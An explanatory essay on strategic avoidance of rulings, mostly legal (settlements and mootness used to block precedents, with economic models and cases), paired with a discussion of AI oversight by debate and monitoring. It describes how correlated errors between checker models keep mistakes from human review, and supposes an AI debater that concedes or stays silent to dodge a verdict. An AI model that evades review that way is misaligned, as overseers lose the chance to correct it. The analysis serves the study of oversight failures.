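# Strategic Avoidance of Adjudication by Litigants and by AI Agents Under Review

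## What it means to avoid a ruling

Adjudication is a decision on the merits of a disputed question by a judge, who may be a person or an AI system. Judges mostly decide questions that others bring to them, and those with the most to lose from a decision can often influence whether one is made. Strategic avoidance means ending a dispute, or never raising it, because a party expects a decision to harm it more than giving up the matter at hand would. Litigants do this by settling or withdrawing appeals. A related problem arises in AI oversight when AI systems check one another's work and a judge steps in only if the checkers object or disagree.

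In November 1997 the school board of Piscataway, New Jersey, settled with a white teacher who had sued it for race discrimination. The US Supreme Court had been due to hear the board's appeal eight weeks later, and because of the settlement it never ruled on the case. Civil rights leaders from outside the case put up more than $308,000 of the $433,500 settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civil Rights Leaders Pay to Settle Key Bias Case*, because they feared that the justices would use the case to outlaw most affirmative action.

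Suppose two language models each check the claim "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and both accept it. A system that calls in a human only when the models disagree won't flag the mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Nobody paid anyone here, and neither model had a reason to avoid human review, but in both cases the person who could have decided the question never got to do so.

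### From claim to precedent

A federal civil case in the United States begins when a plaintiff files a complaint, which describes a harm and the remedy the plaintiff wants, such as money, an order to do or stop doing something, or a declaration of the parties' rights. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage known as discovery. Either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that no factual dispute requires a trial and that the law clearly favours its side. Any remaining claims go to trial before a judge or jury.

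The parties can also settle, typically with the defendant paying something and the plaintiff dropping the claim. They can settle as late as the jury's deliberations, and the terms often stay private. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that judges encourage settlement to avoid the expense and delay of a trial.

Federal civil trials have become very rare. District courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. It fell partly because the caseload nearly doubled, but also because the number of trials dropped from 9,263 to 1,681. These figures do not measure avoidance, because judges' orders end many cases before trial, the tables do not count settlements separately, and most people who settle probably do so for ordinary reasons.

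The losing side can appeal. A panel, usually of three judges, then checks whether the proceedings were fair and whether the lower court applied the law correctly, without hearing witnesses or taking new evidence. Its decision can affect people outside the case because it can become precedent, a ruling that binds or guides later cases. Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Which Court Is Binding?* (2017) distinguishes binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow or ignore. A decision of the federal appeal court in Philadelphia is binding on trial courts in New Jersey but only persuasive to a court in Texas. To get a federal rule that applies nationwide, litigants need a decision from the Supreme Court, which hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year, while the appeal courts below it handle more than 50,000, according to U.S. Courts.

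A case matters more to outsiders as it moves up through the courts, but the parties keep the power to end it. Under the Supreme Court's Rule 46.1, which Ballotpedia's *Department of Education v. Career Colleges and Schools of Texas* quotes, the clerk dismisses a case "without further reference to the Court" once all parties agree in writing and pay any fees due. In June, the Oregon Department of Justice (2026) and its opponents used the rule in a short joint letter to withdraw a petition after settling a class action, without needing any justice's approval.

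### Overseeing work the judge cannot check

A person overseeing an AI system may be unable to check its work directly because there is too much of it or because they lack the expertise. Debate, monitoring and referral address this problem by giving part of the checking to other models.

In debate, two AI debaters argue before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) gives the example of choosing the best place for a holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and a human can hardly tell whether that is right. Bob answers that Bali is better, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute narrows until it reaches a claim the human can judge without comparing every possible destination.

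OpenAI tried a toy version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, while two debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with the debaters' pixels. But because OpenAI had assigned the debaters opposing answers, every game involved a dispute, and the experiment could not show what happens when a debater would rather not argue.

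A monitor is a person or model that inspects another's work and can report it to the judge. The judge depends on these reports. Gorbett and colleagues note that language models now grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply the scores used to train other models, and monitor the behaviour of systems in use. They are cheaper and faster than human annotators.

Referral means sending an output to a human or other judge instead of accepting it. Technical papers call it deferral or escalation. Disagreement between models is a common trigger. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract data from eight papers on knee surgery. The idea was that a human would verify the entries where the two models differed. Both models were fully correct on 315 of 384 entries. Both were incorrect on 15, and the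 human would check those entries only if their wrong answers differed.

The same device appears in medical question answering. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, gave exam questions to three copies of one model, each in a different specialist role. A rule that sends a clinician every question on which the three first votes are not unanimous would refer 10 to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and the exam, and lower the error rate among the rest by 3.3 to 15.2 percentage points. The referrals would take clinicians' time, and they would miss any wrong answer on which all three copies agreed.

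### Three conditions

An exit from a dispute, or a silence that keeps one from starting, is strategic avoidance when three conditions hold together:

1. Control: a party decides, alone or with its opponent, whether the judge sees the matter.
2. Fear of the ruling: that party expects a ruling to cost it more than the matter is worth.
3. Residue: its exit leaves an error or an open question that affects others.

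The fear has to be of the ruling itself and what would follow from it. Saving on lawyers' bills is a different motive, and the standard economic account of settlement is based on it. *Settlement*, by Daughety and Reinganum, surveys models in which a trial costs both sides money that a deal would save. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant, neither of whom fears the ruling, both expect an award of $20,000, and each would spend $5,000 on the trial. The plaintiff would end up with $15,000 and the defendant would be out $25,000, so both would be better off settling for any amount between those figures.

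A repeat player, meaning a party that expects many similar disputes, also weighs how a ruling would affect later cases. If the same defendant expects a ruling to add $2,000 to the cost of each of 100 later claims, it should be willing to pay up to $225,000 to settle a $20,000 case. The models can account for this, since Daughety and Reinganum let a party's payoff include its reputation and other future benefits. A rough way to separate the motives is to ask whether the party would still have left the case if the ruling were secret and bound nobody else. The driver of a dented car would have. The repeat player might have settled too, but for far less than $225,000.

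People outside a dispute should care whether it ends in a ruling because of what a ruling leaves behind. Much of the settlement literature treats a trial as the inefficient result of a failed bargain, but Daughety and Reinganum add that the real possibility of trial may be necessary for case law to develop. Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a petition about an insurer's data breach because the parties had settled. The dismissal left in place an appeal court's ruling that two people whose driver's licence numbers had appeared on the dark web could sue for damages. That ruling binds the lower courts of one circuit, and courts elsewhere still have no answer from the Supreme Court.

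It is unknown whether anyone in that case feared the answer. Outsiders can usually see control and residue, but they can seldom see fear. Piscataway is unusual because the board's own lawyer explained to the press that civil rights groups were worried about a sweeping decision (Walsh, 1997, *N.J. District Settles Case On Race Bias*).

Several similar behaviours don't count as avoiding a ruling because they fail at least one of the conditions. Two debaters who agree because the answer is correct leave nothing unresolved. A debater who persuades or deceives the judge still gets a ruling. In OpenAI's digit game, the liar won 11.1% of the time, and each of those games ended in a wrong ruling that a better judge might have got right. A better judge makes no difference if the case never reaches the judge. A monitor that overlooks a flaw is not acting out of fear of a ruling, since it does not know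 there is anything to rule on. This case is harder to classify, because the monitor's silence can still determine whether the judge looks.

### Four examples

| Example | Control | Fear of the ruling | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers settle a minor accident for convenience | Yes | No | No |
| An insurer pays one claim to protect a policy clause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A debater concedes because it was wrong | Yes | No | No |
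| Two copies of one model share a blind spot | Yes, without choosing | No | Yes |

The accident is an easy case because only the drivers care who had right of way at that junction that afternoon, and a day in court would cost them more than repairing the dent.

The insurer meets every condition. It pays in full because a court might read an exclusion narrowly, and thousands of its other policies contain the same exclusion. Those customers still don't know whether the clause would hold. Something like this may have happened in January 2024. The drug company Merck had claimed roughly $700 million for a 2017 cyberattack, and its insurers relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. A state appeal court had already ruled against eight of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Merck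 $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported that three insurers then told New Jersey's supreme court of a settlement just before argument was due to start, in a case that could have set a national precedent. Neither account gives a motive, and the insurers could have settled simply because $700 million was at stake. Baharad (2025), in *Essays on the Economic Analysis of Liability Insurance*, argues that liability insurers can also gain more generally from leaving the law unclear, because uncertain liability makes people want more insurance.

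The debater's case is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A concession is one party's acceptance of the other's claim or objection, which removes it from dispute, so the debater controls what the judge sees. It may also expect to lose. But it concedes because the other side is right, it would do so even if losing carried no penalty, and the remaining answer is correct. A judge who cannot check the answer cannot easily distinguish this from a debater giving up a point it should have won.

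Then the two copies. Their joint answer works as the switch that brings in the human or doesn't, though neither copy sets out to work it. Gorbett and colleagues give the arithmetic. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, both would miss the same claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Two copies of a checker that miss the same 10% of false claims have a correlation of 1, so the formula gives a joint miss rate of 10%, the same as for one copy alone.

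Real pairs fall somewhere in between. In the first, independent votes that Nguyen and colleagues recorded, the three copies were unanimous and wrong on 5 to 19% of all questions. Swapping in a different model helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time on one large set of benchmarks, and the rate was only about two points higher when one company made both. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, since two models guessing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Chance does not explain the trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which corrects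 for accuracy and still finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, because much of that share comes from each model's own error rate. On average, disagreement between the two models revealed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. These figures come from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they may not apply to the strongest current systems.

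The shared blind spot is avoidance in effect but not in intent. Control and residue are present, but fear of the ruling, which avoidance in intent also requires, is missing. The distinction makes no difference to the person who relies on the unreviewed answer, but it matters a good deal to whoever has to fix the system. A penalty for conceding might change the behaviour of a debater that dodges verdicts, but it will not change two copies that both take sixty-one to be the larger number, because neither knows there is anything to contest.

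Intent is also hard to define for a model, which may concede out of a habit learned in training without forecasting anything. Its behaviour can still provide some evidence. Researchers can make the consequences of an adverse ruling worse for the model, keep the merits of the question the same, and count how often it concedes or stays silent. If it does so more often as the consequences worsen, it can be treated as intending to avoid rulings, whatever is happening inside it.

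## Settling to prevent a precedent

A litigant's fear of a ruling is easier to put into numbers than a language model's, because litigants can pay to avoid one.

### The settlement range

In the simplest case, a dispute affects only the plaintiff and the defendant. The plaintiff claims an amount J and has a probability p of winning. A trial would cost the plaintiff c_P and the defendant c_D, and both sides agree on all these figures. The plaintiff expects to net pJ − c_P from a trial, so it should refuse to settle for less. The defendant expects to lose pJ + c_D, so it should refuse to pay more. Any payment between these two amounts suits both sides, as Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2019) explain in describing the standard model. The range is c_P + c_D wide.

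Now suppose that the defendant is a repeat player and the plaintiff is not. If the plaintiff wins, the precedent will cost the defendant L in later cases. If the defendant wins, a favourable precedent will save it G. The most it should pay to settle becomes

pJ + c_D + pL − (1 − p)G.

The plaintiff doesn't expect to be in court again and still accepts anything above pJ − c_P. A deal is therefore possible whenever

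c_P + c_D + pL − (1 − p)G ≥ 0.

J cancels out, so in this model the size of the claim affects the price of a settlement but not whether the case settles.

Let J be $100,000, each side's costs $20,000, L $5 million and G $1 million.

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays, ignoring precedent | Most the defendant pays, counting precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
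| 60% | $40,000 | $80,000 | $2,680,000 |
| 30% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $850,000 |
| 10% | −$10,000 | $30,000 | −$370,000 |

If the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, the defendant would pay up to $2.68 million to settle a $100,000 claim. A plaintiff who knew this and settled halfway between that amount and the least it would accept would receive $1.36 million. If the plaintiff's chance is 10%, the defendant expects to gain $370,000 from a trial and would refuse even a settlement that cost it nothing. The defendant prefers a trial to a free settlement when the plaintiff's chance is below 16%.

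The defendant may still not get the trial it wants, because a plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning expects to lose $10,000 by continuing. The plaintiff would rather drop the claim, if the rules on ending a case allow it.

This affects which precedents courts set. Suppose the plaintiff's costs were only $5,000, so that anyone with at least a 5% chance of winning would be willing to go to trial. Suppose also that many such cases came up, each raising a different legal question, with the plaintiffs' chances spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If all of them went to trial, plaintiffs would win half. But the defendant would settle with every plaintiff whose chance was above about 16%, and would win roughly nine in ten of the remaining cases. Someone who read only the resulting precedents would think the law strongly favoured the defendant.

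### When both sides care about the rule

The defendant can pay to avoid the precedent because the plaintiff puts no value on it. The result is different if a trade union sues an employers' federation over an overtime rule that will apply to all their members. The union would then gain whatever the federation lost from an adverse precedent, and lose whatever the federation gained from a favorable one. The least the union should accept is pJ − c_P + pL − (1 − p)G. With the same figures and a 60% chance of the union winning, that is $2.64 million, and the most the federation should pay is $2.68 million. The precedent terms are the same on both sides, so they cancel, and the settlement range is $40,000 wide, as it would be if no precedent were at stake. The two sides may well settle to save legal fees, but the precedent gives them no extra reason to.

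More generally, let L_D be what a plaintiff's win would cost the defendant in future and L_P what it would be worth to the plaintiff. Let G_D be what a defence win would be worth to the defendant and G_P what it would cost the plaintiff. The gap between the most one side will pay and the least the other will take is

c_P + c_D + p(L_D − L_P) − (1 − p)(G_D − G_P).

So avoidance needs unequal stakes, though even those may matter less than the formula implies. Marco and Walsh (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Precedent*, modelled patent owners and users who can agree on a licence before any dispute starts. If they go to court instead, both lose the benefit of that licence, and in the model this loss offsets the effect of unequal stakes on how often cases are litigated and how often plaintiffs win. The result depends on the parties having had a chance to make a deal before the dispute,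 which someone injured by a company's product usually did not have.

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, gave the classic account of why stakes are so often unequal. Repeat players such as insurers and prosecutors come to court regularly, while an accident victim or a divorcing spouse usually comes once and cares about the immediate result. A repeat player can also "play for rules" by settling where it expects a bad rule and fighting where it expects a good one. Galanter cites carmakers that could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer's case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted a favourable reading of a statute. The US government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. It is unclear whether this selectivity helped much, since the government won about 70% of its appeals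 and appellants in general won about two-thirds. Galanter presented the essay as conjecture, and noted that only a small fraction of litigation involves any disagreement about what the rule is.

### Piscataway v. Taxman

The people who most feared a ruling in the Piscataway case were not parties to it. The school board needed to cut a teaching post in 1989. State law required it to lay off the newest tenured teacher, but Sharon Taxman, who was white, and Debra Williams, who was black, had started on the same day. The board kept Williams, the only black teacher in the business education department, for the sake of diversity. The federal government sued the board in 1992 under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, and Taxman joined the suit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States and Taxman v. Piscataway Township*. A trial judge ruled against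 the board in 1993.

The federal appeal court in Philadelphia agreed in 1996, by eight votes to four. It held that employers could prefer a worker because of race only to remedy past discrimination. Walsh reported that the government switched to the board's side under President Clinton, then argued at the Supreme Court that the board had broken the law but that the appeal court had gone too far.

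The Supreme Court agreed in June 1997 to hear the board's appeal. Civil rights lawyers met in July to work on briefs supporting the board. Gwendolyn Gregory, a lawyer for the National School Boards Association, told the Los Angeles Times that the lawyers at the meeting only wanted to talk about making the case go away, because "they thought they were going to lose". Taxman's lawyer, Stephen Klausner, got the first call about a settlement on 14 November. Taxman thought the offer left too little for legal fees, and the talks went on until the total reached $433,500. The board approved the settlement five to three the following Thursday, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in December.

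Taxman got $186,000, which Walsh describes as a $144,000 back-pay award plus interest, though the Los Angeles Times puts the award at $123,000. The rest of the settlement covered legal costs. The Black Leadership Forum, a coalition that included leaders of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), supplied about 71% of the settlement. Joseph Lowery, a former SCLC president, said that individual donors had given the money over several months, but he declined to name them. The board's share was about $125,000, close to the back pay the courts had already awarded Taxman.

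Hugh Price of the Urban League, which helped to arrange the deal, defended it by saying that "bad cases make bad law". Jesse Jackson also blamed the facts of the case, in which a teacher had lost her job, and accused the right of using them to distort the purpose of affirmative action. Opponents of affirmative action saw the settlement as an admission that the policy was unlawful. Clint Bolick, a conservative lawyer, spoke of panic. Gerald Reynolds of the Center for New Black Leadership asked what would have happened if wealthy racists had paid to keep *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, away from the Supreme Court in 1954. Even Alan Morrison, a Supreme Court lawyer who had planned to help the board's attorney rehearse, called the deal a terrible show of weakness. The lawyers on both sides said the settlement was in their clients' interests, and Klausner said that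 only Taxman's wishes counted.

In the formula's terms, the outside groups brought a stake, L, that the board alone did not have. Taxman wanted the case closed and had no similar stake on the other side. The organisations that wanted a nationwide ruling against racial preferences did have such a stake, but they were not parties and could not refuse the money. The donors had paid to stop the appeal court's rule from spreading to the whole country, though the decision still stood in its own circuit.

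### How later plaintiffs respond

So far L and G have simply been given. Models of sequential suits work them out from what later plaintiffs do.

Che and Yi (1993), in *The Role of Precedents in Repeated Litigation*, modelled a defendant facing a series of plaintiffs who know more about their own claims than it does. Courts in the model follow precedent, so the first result changes the odds in later cases. According to the summary by Bernhardt and Lee (2014), in *Trial Incentives in Sequential Litigation*, this gives the defendant a reason to go to trial against a weak plaintiff it might otherwise have settled with, because a win creates a favourable precedent.

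In Che and Yi's model, later plaintiffs sue however the first case ends. In Bernhardt and Lee's model, they see how the first case ended before deciding whether to sue. If π is a plaintiff's initial chance of winning and ρ is the correlation between trial outcomes, a plaintiff's win in the first trial raises the next plaintiff's chance to π + ρ(1 − π), and a loss lowers it to (1 − ρ)π. A settlement gives later plaintiffs no information, so the chance stays at π.

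Suppose a win is worth $100,000, π is 50% and ρ is 0.6, so the next plaintiff's chance of winning becomes 80% after a plaintiff's win and 20% after a loss. Each side spends $20,000 preparing a case and another $10,000 if it goes to trial. A plaintiff with a 50% chance sues because the expected award of $50,000 exceeds the $30,000 cost. A plaintiff with a 20% chance expects only $20,000 and does not sue.

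If the defendant settles the first case, every later plaintiff sues. The model lets the defendant make a single final offer, so each later plaintiff settles for $40,000, and preparation brings the defendant's spending to $60,000 per plaintiff. If the defendant tries the first case and loses, it spends $90,000 per later plaintiff. If it wins, it spends nothing on them, because nobody sues. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is $45,000, which is $15,000 less per later plaintiff than if it had settled the first case. Trying the first case costs the defendant $20,000 more than settling it, so two later plaintiffs are enough to make a trial worthwhile. In the earlier notation, L is $30,000 and G is $60,000 per later plaintiff, so the defendant would gain more from a win than it would lose from a defeat.

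The result is fragile. If the award doubles, a plaintiff with a 20% chance of winning expects $40,000, which is enough to sue. The first trial then deters nobody, and the defendant goes back to settling. Bernhardt and Lee call the conditions for a trial demanding: a defence win must discourage later plaintiffs, a settlement must not discourage them, and the expected saving must exceed both sides' trial costs in the first case. They also report that a related model by Wickelgren, which leaves out the cost of preparing a case, gives the opposite result: the prospect of later suits leads the parties to settle cases that would otherwise go to trial.

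Defendants also have reason to fight because paying may invite more claims. *Do the 'Haves' Still Come out Ahead?* notes that a repeat player that gives in too easily may face higher demands next time, although repeat players often settle quietly when they expect to lose. Galanter gives the example of car accident claims, where lawyers share news of settlements and past payments work a little like precedents. Bernhardt and Lee also consider people with no real case, who sue because a defendant can't tell them from genuine victims without paying for a trial. This makes the defendant more eager to take the first case to trial.

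The settlement formula can account for the objection that settling attracts more claims. If those claims would cost the defendant R, the most it would pay to settle falls by R. To rule out a deal, R would have to exceed $2.64 million in the table's 60% case, but only $840,000 in the 30% case. The fear of copycats can therefore make a defendant fight claims it would otherwise have settled, but mostly ones it has a good chance of winning. Unless R is very large, the defendant will still settle the cases that could set the precedents it most fears.

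### Paying for silence

A defendant can also try to reduce R by keeping the settlement secret. In *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, Daughety and Reinganum (2002) modelled one defendant and two injured people, neither of whom at first knows who caused the harm. The first to find out sues. The second is most likely to discover that they too have a case if there is a trial, less likely if there is an open settlement, and least likely if the settlement is confidential. The first plaintiff can therefore demand extra money for agreeing to confidentiality.

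In the model, confidentiality makes the first case more likely to settle. If the second person sues, that case is more likely to go to trial. The first plaintiff gains and the second loses, and on average plaintiffs are worse off and defendants better off. Secrecy is not a reliable sign of a guilty defendant, because under confidentiality the first plaintiff asks for a sum that a wider range of defendants will pay, including less culpable ones.

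Daughety and Reinganum illustrate this with a suit by 178 residents of two trailer parks in North Carolina, who alleged that the oil company Conoco had let petrol leak into their drinking water. Conoco settled partway through the trial, and the court sealed the terms. A clerk then gave a copy to a newspaper reporter by mistake, and the paper published the main details on its front page. The court held the paper and the reporter in contempt. It based the civil penalty on how much more Conoco, which was defending more than fifty similar claims at the time, would probably have to spend on future suits. The penalty was therefore an estimate of what secrecy had been worth to Conoco. An appeal court later threw out the contempt findings because of procedural errors.

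Figures on confidential settlements are rare. When the parties drop a suit and sign a private agreement not to discuss it, the court record shows only a voluntary dismissal. Daughety and Reinganum found no systematic data on how common such settlements are.

### Evidence from patents

Patents offer a better test, because researchers can follow the same patent from one suit to the next. The repeat player here is the plaintiff, who owns the patent. A ruling that the patent is invalid generally ends the owner's claims against everyone else, so an owner with many targets has much more to lose than any one of them.

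Allison, Walker and Lemley (2010), in *Patent Quality and Settlement among Repeat Patent Litigants*, reasoned that repeat litigants should settle more of their cases and take only the best to trial. They compared 106 patents that had each been litigated in at least eight suits with 343 that had been litigated in only one. Cases over the more heavily litigated patents settled 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the others, according to a summary in Written Description's *Allison, Lemley & Walker* (2011).

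That fits the first half of the prediction, but the second half failed badly. Owners of the most-litigated patents won only 10.7% of the cases that reached judgment, against 47.3% for owners of patents litigated once. It is unlikely that they were holding back their weak cases and trying their strong ones, unless they were very bad at judging which were which.

Allison and colleagues considered several explanations. The owners may claim more than their patents cover, or the stakes may differ in ways that private licences hide. Suits over these patents also tend to name more defendants, which is associated with fewer wins, but that doesn't explain why the owners didn't drop the defendants who refused to settle. Software patents made up 74.1% of the most-litigated group and 20.8% of the other, according to passages reproduced in ESP Wiki's *Patent Quality and Settlement Among Repeat Patent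 Litigants*, a page from a campaign against software patents. Software patent owners won 12.9% of judgments on the merits, compared with 37.1% for owners of other patents. Software patent owners were also slightly more likely to settle, so part of the 6.5-point gap in settlements may reflect the type of patent rather than any fear of losing the patent.

Risch (2023) complicates the software explanation. The study compared patents enforced by highly litigious companies that make no products with patents enforced by randomly chosen plaintiffs, across more than 2,000 cases over 25 years. After it controlled for who had obtained each patent and who was enforcing it, software patents were no longer significantly more likely to be held invalid.

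The patent data therefore give only modest support to the avoidance explanation. They don't distinguish owners who settle to protect a patent from owners who sue many companies in the hope of quick payments, since both would settle often. In either case, settlement lets potentially invalid patents stay in force (La Belle, 2014). *A Classic at 25*, an earlier commentary on Galanter's essay and the research it inspired, questioned the wider theory, arguing that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation.

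### The social media trials

More than 3,000 suits in a California state proceeding accuse social media companies of designing addictive products that harm young people. The companies deny it. The court picks some of the suits as bellwethers, or test cases, to go to trial first. Several settlements in Los Angeles in 2026 let companies avoid a verdict in these test cases, which would have been less binding than a precedent.

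A jury's verdict in a test case gives both sides information about the remaining claims, even though it does not bind the other plaintiffs or create a rule of law. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman says test trials are meant to answer whether the claims are likely to succeed and, if so, what each is worth. This information alone can give a defendant a large L. For example, a bad verdict that raised the price of settling 3,000 claims by $10,000 each would cost the defendants $30 million on top of the award.

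Snap and TikTok settled with a 20-year-old woman before the first test trial, which ended in a $6 million award to her against Meta and Google. Meta is appealing the award. In July, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a Florida teenager, who then withdrew his remaining claim against Meta five days before trial (Law360, *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*).

The next trial was to combine the cases of an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi and a 16-year-old girl from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled some weeks before it. Meta settled with the girl and then with the woman, and its lawyer told the judge about the second deal on 30 October, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Snap, the last defendant, settled on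 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. The terms of all the settlements are confidential.

Goldman complained that settling test cases defeats their purpose, which is to sample the claims. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, said that every settlement leaves both sides with less information for valuing the remaining cases. The plaintiffs may lose more, since each company knows what it paid and the plaintiffs in the other suits mostly don't.

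Meta and Snap may have paid to keep a second verdict from raising the price of everyone else's claim, but the people Bansal interviewed offered other explanations. Sarah Gardner, who runs a child safety group and has long criticised Snap, thought the company was afraid of its internal documents coming out at trial. The documents would become public even if Snap won, so this is a fear of the trial more than of the verdict. Dickinson thought the companies had decent defences, especially on whether a particular feature had caused the harm, but didn't trust a jury to follow them and were settling cases they might have won to avoid the risk of a huge award. Meta had also agreed in August to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, so it may have been trying to end the whole dispute.

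The plaintiffs' side doesn't fit the simple model either. The two teenagers were one-time plaintiffs, but some of their lawyers expect to bring more of these cases and would benefit from a good verdict. Their trial counsel, Mark Lanier, said "we will keep trying these cases", according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). Bernhardt and Lee allow for lawyers like this, who value what later clients would learn from a trial. But the client still decides whether to settle, and a teenager offered enough money has little reason to hold out to help later plaintiffs.

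In principle, the price could reveal the motive, because a payment far above pJ + c_D is hard to explain by the case alone. Here the price is secret, and even a $3 million payment would look ordinary to anyone who gave the plaintiff an even chance of an award similar to the $6 million verdict already on record. A low price wouldn't rule out fear of the verdict, because a frightened defendant still pays no more than it has to. Piscataway's $433,500 payment roughly covered Taxman's back pay, interest and legal costs, so the amount alone would not have revealed the motive.

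## Ending a case before the court can rule

A defendant can't settle without the plaintiff's consent, and a plaintiff who wants a precedent may refuse every offer. The defendant can instead hand over everything the plaintiff asked for, or stop the disputed conduct, and then argue that the case is moot, meaning that nothing is left for the court to decide between the parties. A federal court that agrees must dismiss the case, because Article III of the US Constitution limits its power to "cases" and "controversies".

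### Paying the claim in full

Joshua Jarrett received 8,876 tokens of the cryptocurrency Tezos in 2019 through staking, in which holders commit tokens and computing power to the network in return for new tokens. The IRS, the US tax agency, treated the new tokens as income on the day he received them. Jarrett argued that he owed no tax on them until he sold them. He paid the tax, asked for a $3,793 refund, waited six months and then sued, according to Justia's *Jarrett v. United States* (2023).

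The IRS responded with a cheque for the full amount plus interest, but Jarrett refused to cash it. Current Federal Tax Developments' *IRS Grant of Refund Moots Case* (2022) explains that he had sued to get a decision that other taxpayers could rely on. The government's lawyers replied, in a motion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Refund Suit Is Moot, Government Says in Motion to Dismiss*, that he could not turn down a full refund to get an advisory opinion. The trial court dismissed the suit in 2022, and Chief Judge Sutton upheld the dismissal for the federal appeal court in Cincinnati the next year in *Jarrett v. United States*.

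At oral argument, Sutton had asked the government, "Why not just clarify that his position is your position?", according to a letter from Jarrett's lawyers, Consovoy McCarthy's *Jarrett v. United States, 22-6023, Rule 28(j) Supplemental Authority* (2023). But the government didn't share Jarrett's position, and while the appeal was pending, the IRS published a ruling that staking rewards are income as soon as the taxpayer gains control of them. Journal of Accountancy's *Cryptoasset staking challenge dismissed as moot after government's concession* reports that Sutton accepted that the IRS might therefore refuse similar refunds in future, but held that this had no bearing on Jarrett's 2019 taxes.

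The IRS refunded Jarrett $3,793 and left its rule in place for other taxpayers. The refund doesn't prove that the IRS feared losing, since $3,793 would not pay for many hours of litigation. The government also resisted Jarrett's attempt to make it explain the refund. He sued again in October 2024 over his taxes for another year.

An unaccepted offer to pay does not end a case. Jose Gomez sued a marketing firm, Campbell-Ewald, over a text message advertising the US Navy that he said he had never agreed to receive. He wanted to represent everyone else who had received one without consenting. The firm's campaign had reached more than 100,000 people, and the law allowed up to $1,500 per message, so it could have owed close to $150 million. It offered Gomez $1,503, more than he could have won individually, according to NCLC's *Supreme Court Issues Important Decision Supporting Class Actions*.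 He let the offer lapse, but the firm argued that it had made his case moot.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Campbell-Ewald Company v. Gomez* in 2016 (SCOTUSblog). Ginsburg (2016) reasoned from contract law that a lapsed offer binds nobody, so Gomez had neither the money nor an enforceable promise of it and still had something to sue for. The dissenters thought an offer of full compensation left the court nothing to decide. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but relied on an older rule that required a defendant to hand over the whole sum before the plaintiff sued (Venable, 2016).

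Ginsburg left open what would happen if a defendant deposited the full amount in an account payable to the plaintiff and the trial court then entered judgment for that amount. Later in 2016, the federal appeals court in San Francisco refused to let the insurer Allstate end a proposed class action by putting $20,000 in escrow. Jarrett was in a weaker position than Gomez because the IRS had actually sent the money and he was not suing on behalf of other taxpayers whose claims would have remained unpaid.

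### Stopping the challenged conduct

New York City used to forbid people licensed to keep a handgun at home from taking it to a second home or a shooting range outside the city. The New York State Rifle and Pistol Association and several gun owners challenged the ban as unconstitutional and lost in two courts. In January 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear their appeal. The city then changed the rule to allow both trips, and the state changed its law so that the city could not restore the ban.

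In April 2020 the Court held that the challenge to the old rule was moot because the plaintiffs now had exactly what they had asked for. Justice Alito, writing for three dissenters, pointed out that the city had defended the ban as necessary for public safety until the Court took the case, then said that dropping it would make nobody less safe. He thought the Court was letting litigants manipulate its docket.

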